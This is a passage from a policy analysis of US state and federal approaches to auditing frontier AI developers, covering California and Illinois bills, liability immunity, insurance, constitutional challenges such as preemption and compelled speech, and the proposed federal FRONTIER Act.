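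The bargain has some appeal because a certifier could demand more care than a court would, and a company might willingly open its records in return for legal certainty. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes serious problems. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry. The attorney general could not have changed an applicant's plan. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Immunity would have left injured people to bear the loss while giving developers less reason to be careful. The state's business lobby and its plaintiffs' lawyers, who rarely oppose the same bill, both opposed this one.

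Legislators dropped the immunity from SB 813 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028, and states that developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that met a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

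This is a much better use of an audit. Dunmore could show a jury a thorough report on its filters as evidence of care, and the victims' lawyers could point out that the auditor never looked at the contractors' accounts. A lenient audit would be weaker evidence than a strict one, so Dunmore would have a small reason to choose a strict auditor. The arrangement's weakness is that it is optional. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, because it feared a separate Californian auditing regime, while OpenAI supported both.

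Illinois's SB 3444, which is separate from the state's audit law, offered companies more protection while requiring less of them. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

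The bill doesn't require an outside audit, and nobody would judge whether the protocol was adequate. Suppose Dunmore's protocol describes its 200-question weapons quiz, a passing score and a basic filter. Dunmore follows it, and a criminal then uses the model to kill 300 people. A court might well find the quiz careless, but carelessness falls short of recklessness, so the victims would probably get nothing from Dunmore. Dunmore's expected saving from buying the monitoring system, $10 million in the earlier arithmetic, would therefore fall to almost zero.

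SB 3444 gives a company a strong reason to have a protocol and follow it, but also a reason to promise as little as possible. SB 53 has the same fault, but far more money is at stake under SB 3444. The protection applies only to the largest disasters, where liability was already weakest. If a state wants to offer legal protection in exchange for scrutiny, it would make more sense to require an adequacy review first and to protect the company only up to some limit.

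### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance could in theory fix part of this. An insurer that would have to pay for Dunmore's disaster would want to inspect the company and charge it less for good safeguards. The insurer could also refuse to cover Dunmore, which would then have to improve its safeguards if it needed insurance to operate.

How well this works depends on how much cover the company buys. At a 1% risk, a policy that paid up to $300 million would have a fair price of about $3 million a year. A $50 million monitoring system that halved the risk would save Dunmore only $1.5 million a year, too little to justify buying it. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the fair price without the system would be $100 million a year, before the insurer added anything for its costs and uncertainty. The system would then save $50 million a year, enough to cover its cost.

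Insurers may not be willing to sell such a policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources gave a much lower figure. The next month it reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them generative AI exclusions for general liability policies since January 2026.

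Other insurers are entering the market, but mostly to cover more ordinary failures. Some firms in the Lloyd's market in London will pay when a business loses money because a chatbot gave wrong answers, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018. They can price these policies because the failures are frequent and fairly small. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

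Nuclear power is the usual precedent for this kind of insurance. American operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance and then contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. But Congress capped the industry's total liability, at roughly $16 billion today, so a sufficiently bad accident would still leave victims or taxpayers to pay the rest. A similar pool among five AI developers would be small, and the companies would have to agree on how to measure each other's risk, which would require something like an audit.

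### What an audit can borrow from the rest

Disclosure and compliance audits complement each other. Disclosure gives auditors published claims to check, and the public needs auditors to compare those claims with records it cannot see. Incident reports can also help auditors decide where to look first.

A federal laboratory with classified knowledge can judge a model's answers about weapons better than a private auditor can. The auditor can then check that the company fixed the problems the laboratory found and released the corrected version. Courts and insurers could use the auditor's report, provided that the law doesn't give companies automatic immunity for having one.

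A release gate would let one outsider decide whether a model can be released. Every other arrangement here leaves that decision to the company unless a regulator or court intervenes, so a gate would be more a different kind of rule than a complement to them.

| Method | Evidence it produces | Timing | Independence | Power to stop a release | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53) | The company's plan, test summaries and incident reports | At release, every three months, and after incidents | Low; the company writes it | None in itself | Vague promises and narrow reporting rules |
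| Government testing (US and UK) | Direct tests, sometimes informed by secrets | Often before release | High, but access depends on the company | None | Companies can decline or ignore it |
| EU regime | Risk reports, outside tests and the Commission's own evaluations | Before release and afterwards | Mixed; the company usually picks the evaluator | Yes, though no prior approval is necessary | Short record; exceptions to outside testing |
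| Liability | Internal records and testimony | Usually after harm, and slowly | High; a court decides | Only by court order | Damage can exceed the company's assets |
| Insurance | The insurer's inspection and price | Before cover starts and at renewal | Fairly high; the insurer's money is at stake | Only if cover is compulsory | Insurers exclude or cap the largest losses |
| Compliance audit (Illinois) | A check of records against the company's plan and the law | Yearly, from 2028 | Moderate; the company picks and pays | None | A weak plan can pass |
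| Pre-release gate (proposed) | An outside finding on the model itself | Before each release | Depends on who appoints the examiner | Yes | Nobody can yet prove that a capable model is safe |

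## Whether a state has the power and reach to impose audits

Illinois has an audit law, and California may place evaluators inside its AI companies, but a federal court could strike down either measure and Congress could override both. The risk depends on what the state demands. Most of the legal objections are stronger against a release ban, which keeps a company from selling a model until an outsider approves it, than against a compliance audit, which makes the company open its records and publish a summary.

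The law firm Akerman, which analyzed the Illinois bill shortly before the governor signed it, doesn't expect courts to get seriously involved until mid-to-late 2027, because the audits don't start until 2028.

### Preemption

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by listing the kinds it wants to displace. Courts can also find preemption implied when a company can't obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules leave no room for state ones.

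Each of these requires a federal law, and Congress hasn't passed one on frontier AI safety, so for now preemption is only a small threat to an audit or a release ban. If Congress did pass one, the ban would be in more danger than the audit. The invented company Dunmore AI could easily obey a federal safety law and also let an Illinois auditor read its files. But if the federal law allowed Dunmore to release a model after its own assessment, a state veto would take that choice away. A court could block the veto even if the federal law didn't mention it.

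Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law too, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is trying to do so. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would consider a company deceptive if it steered its model's answers toward undisclosed aims, such as a political agenda. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, report that the FTC considers some state laws "impliedly" preempted if they force companies to do this. Even some supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, had already argued that the agency has little power to override state laws.

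The proposal hardly affects audits, because reading a test log doesn't change a model's answers. It affects a release ban slightly more, because an evaluator might refuse to approve Dunmore's model until it stopped giving accurate instructions for making nerve gas. But Dunmore could tell its users about the safety filter, which would make the filter hard to call deceptive.

### Effects outside the state

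The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this power that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The leading recent case, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from animals kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or lose California customers. The producers argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge and urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down state laws that don't discriminate. But six of the nine justices kept an older balancing test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive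 compared with its local benefits.

The Illinois audit requirement should survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. A developer from Chicago would have the same duties as one from San Francisco, and a fee of about $1 million is small compared with the harm the state wants to prevent. A challenger could argue that a company can't run a separate safety program for one state. Akerman doubts this argument would succeed, partly because the biggest developers presumably have safety policies already.

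A release ban is harder to defend. Suppose Illinois refused to approve Dunmore's model, and Dunmore blocked customers in Illinois but sold the model in the other 49 states. This would closely resemble the pork case, but it would barely protect Illinois, because someone in Indiana could use the model to make a pathogen, and the disease could cross the border. The ban would protect Illinois properly only if Dunmore withdrew the model everywhere, and then one state would be keeping a product off the market nationwide. In the balancing test, Dunmore could argue either that the benefit was too small or that the burden was too large.

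A state would have an even weaker legal case if it tried to control training or internal use in another state without any local sale. The pork decision doesn't support that. California has an advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. The evaluators under AB 1 could do much of their work in offices in California, and a state has wide power over what companies do within its borders. An emergency order to stop a training run at a data center in Texas would be easier to challenge.

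### Compelled publication

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, but much stricter when it makes a company express a view on a disputed subject. Akerman contrasts the Illinois law with California's AB 587, which a federal appeals court objected to because it made social media companies reveal their opinions on matters such as what counts as hate speech.

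A lawsuit over training data may show what judges will let states require of AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used. xAI sued, claiming that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments against other AI laws. A district judge refused to temporarily block the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech, since it gives customers information they can use to choose between models.

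xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to reverse that ruling on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company could nullify other disclosure laws. That is possible, but the decision won't bind the federal courts in Illinois, and a narrow ruling might turn on details that apply only to training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which defends free speech, supports transparency laws.

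Most of what the Illinois audit requires is conduct, such as hiring an auditor and opening files, rather than speech. Only the published summary and report raise a free-speech issue. A finding that Dunmore cut its biology tests from six weeks to two is a fact, while a finding that its safety chief lacks real authority is closer to an opinion. An adequacy review would go further, since Dunmore might have to post on its own website an outsider's view that its plan leaves too much risk. The most informative audits are therefore the most open to a free-speech challenge.

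A legislature could avoid much of this problem by having the auditor send the report to a state agency and letting the agency publish it, so that Dunmore would not be the one speaking. The report would still need redactions, because xAI's trade-secret argument would also apply to publication on a state website.

A company would challenge a release ban as a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing, which courts are especially suspicious of. It would say that a model's answers, or the files that make up the model, are speech. The state would reply that it is regulating what a product can do, as it would with a dangerous drug. Judges haven't settled which view is right. The company's argument is strongest for a model that anyone can download, since posting the files resembles publishing a book, and weakest for an agent that breaks into computers.

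A ban on "unreasonable" risk would also be easier to attack as too vague. Akerman finds several unclear terms in the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, including "single incident" and "materially contribute", but thinks a vagueness challenge would probably fail. Judges might be less forgiving if a company's ability to sell its main product depended on terms like these.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

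President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to look for ways to override state AI laws, but it didn't override any itself. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. It could also limit a state's share of a $42.5 billion broadband program, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which PolicyRisk's *White House Pushes One AI Rule to End State Law Madness* says would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications, so it may not have the power to set such a standard.

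On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined an xAI lawsuit against a Colorado law that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. It is the only state AI law the department has challenged so far, and it isn't a safety law. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that the federal government had never before directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument that has no obvious use against a requirement to audit biosecurity tests. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement didn't mention the new task force.

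Before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a milder one, so the case produced no ruling that other states could learn from. The case did show that a lawsuit can add to political pressure, though Akerman thinks Colorado might have weakened the law anyway because its governor had doubts from the start.

The order hasn't deterred Illinois. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, the audit bill's sponsor, told AP, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." In June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue states under the order or withhold money from them.

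The administration has also become more worried about the models themselves. In a legislative proposal in March 2026, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and not to create a new regulator, ArcaMax reports. A month later, Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release. The model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made this review voluntary.

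On June 12, however, the federal government used its export powers to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to a video summary published with Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). The federal government had in effect restricted a release on safety grounds without an audit law, while still opposing the states' milder rules.

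### What Congress might put in their place

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, licensed auditors would examine the largest developers twice a year. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

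If Congress had passed such a law in mid-2027, the freeze would have lasted until mid-2030. Illinois could not have enforced its audits in 2028 or 2029, and California could not have used AB 1 in that time. Twice-yearly federal audits might have been a fair exchange for Illinois, but states would have been unable to respond to anything the federal rules missed.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In December, Newsweek reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

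The sponsors had meanwhile turned its frontier-model provisions into a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23. One of the bill's two levels of outside checking is a yearly compliance audit for large developers. The audit clause copies much of the Illinois one, including the test of whether the company "substantially complied". Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, had said that "the states shouldn't be doing this" but hoped that state laws would prompt a federal one. The similarity between the two clauses suggests that this was a reasonable strategy.

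Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's plan and safeguards were adequate. No state law now requires an adequacy review.

The standard for that review is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be

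0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

so the model could pass. Many people would object to a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if most of the benefits went to the company and its customers. A private reviewer would have to estimate both figures, although nobody has a reliable way to do so.

The reviewer could not veto a release, so a company told that its safeguards were inadequate could launch anyway, as long as it explained its response. But the reviewer would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Willfully breaking an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

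In return, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The ban has no end date. The bill doesn't define "new". If it means duties that a state adds after the federal law passes, the Illinois audit would survive. If it means any duty beyond what federal law requires, a developer could challenge every part of the Illinois audit that goes further than the federal one.

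AB 1 would be in more trouble because California hasn't passed it yet. The federal bill describes outside audits as including evaluations, access to models, and any approval a developer needs before release. California therefore couldn't assign evaluators or ban the release of models they hadn't approved. Emergency orders to suspend a model don't clearly fall into any of these categories, so California might keep the power to stop a dangerous model but lose the evaluators who could tell it when to do so. A court might still find that a state order interfered with the federal system.

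| Federal measure | Status in December 2026 | Illinois audit law | California's AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Issued December 2025 | Stays in force, but could attract a lawsuit or loss of grants | Same risk if it passes |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed; comments were due July 31 | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not introduced | Unenforceable for three years | Unenforceable for three years |
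| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, not law | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Evaluators probably barred; emergency orders uncertain |

State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the FRONTIER Act. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum fine for a single violation. Illinois could therefore enforce the rules with larger penalties, even if it lost control over what they require.

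The bill drew warmer reactions than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

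The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard is possible. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own plan. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

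### Should states do this at all?

The best argument against state audits is that the danger is national. A pathogen or a computer attack can cross a state line, and so can the harm from a bad rule. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's people. If its legislators delayed a model that hospitals in Ohio wanted, voters in Ohio could not vote them out. This is a serious objection to a release ban but a weak one to a compliance audit, because the audit delays nothing and Ohio's hospitals can ignore the report.

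Companies also worry about conflicting duties. California, New York and Illinois have tried to avoid conflicts by using nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will sell the same models everywhere. But differences remain, and AB 1 would add several more.

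The bigger problem with a patchwork of state laws might be the demand on auditors' time. One state's yearly audits might take 25 full-time people, but five states requiring separate audits would need 125, a large share of the few hundred in the field. Michigan is already considering a bill that would require audits, according to CSIS. States could prevent duplicate audits by accepting each other's reports, much as Illinois would accept an equally rigorous federal audit.

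States also tend to have few technical experts. This matters little for the Illinois audit, which private firms will conduct. But California would have to find evaluators for AB 1, and a state that enforced a release ban would need people who could defend each refusal in court. Its officials would also have to judge weapons risks without the classified information available to federal testers.

Supporters of state action can point out that waiting for Congress has worked poorly. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but passed no safety law of its own. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties called for immediate federal legislation in September 2026. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, but also wanted states to remain able to oversee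 the industry. So a state can consistently prefer a federal audit and still require its own until one exists.

One state's audits can also help other states. Officials in Nebraska can read, for free, a report that Dunmore publishes for Illinois. This makes it less important for every state to pass an audit law, and is a good reason to make the few that exist thorough.

CSIS also praises states as laboratories that try different policies and show Congress what works, which is only partly right for AI audits. When states set different speed limits, researchers can compare deaths on their roads. But the same few companies must obey the AI laws of every state where they operate, so nobody could tell which law had made Dunmore more careful. Mass-casualty disasters are also too rare for researchers to compare their numbers between states. States can still learn practical things, such as what an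 audit costs, whether companies hand over their records and how often auditors find something new.

### Developers and models beyond an audit's reach

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A startup that spent $800 million a year on frontier models and earned $20 million would have too little revenue to need an audit in Illinois. But it would need a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, because its three-year totals would be $60 million and $2.4 billion. If it sold nothing, neither law would require an audit, and only AB 1's spending test would cover it.

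Computing thresholds can also miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it to cover those models.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. The state laws define a developer by its computing power and revenue, so Illinois could in principle require a large Chinese company to undergo an audit. But an Illinois court would need some connection between the company and the state, such as paying customers there. Even then, a fine would have little effect on a company with no American staff or property. The federal government has more options, including trade restrictions and negotiations with other governments.

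American developers could reasonably complain that they must pay for audits while foreign rivals don't. A compliance audit costs little, though, and some customers might prefer a model that an outsider has checked. A release ban would cost developers much more because of the delay.

Downloadable models are the hardest case. If Dunmore runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter or switch the model off when an auditor finds a problem. But if it posts the model's files online in March 2028 and receives its first audit report in February 2029, people all over the world could have copies by then. Some could have retrained the model to remove its refusals, and Dunmore's filters would not run on their machines.

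Legal orders don't control everyone who already has a model's files. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, not a stranger who had downloaded the files months earlier. States could still regulate hospitals and businesses that use the model, but someone planning an attack would ignore those rules.

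The case for checking a model before release is therefore strongest for downloadable models, but so is the free-speech objection. A less risky approach would be for a developer to promise in its safety plan to offer each model through its own servers for several months before posting the files. Outsiders could then look for dangers while the company could still withdraw the model. Illinois doesn't require such a promise, but if Dunmore made one, a compliance auditor could check whether it had waited.
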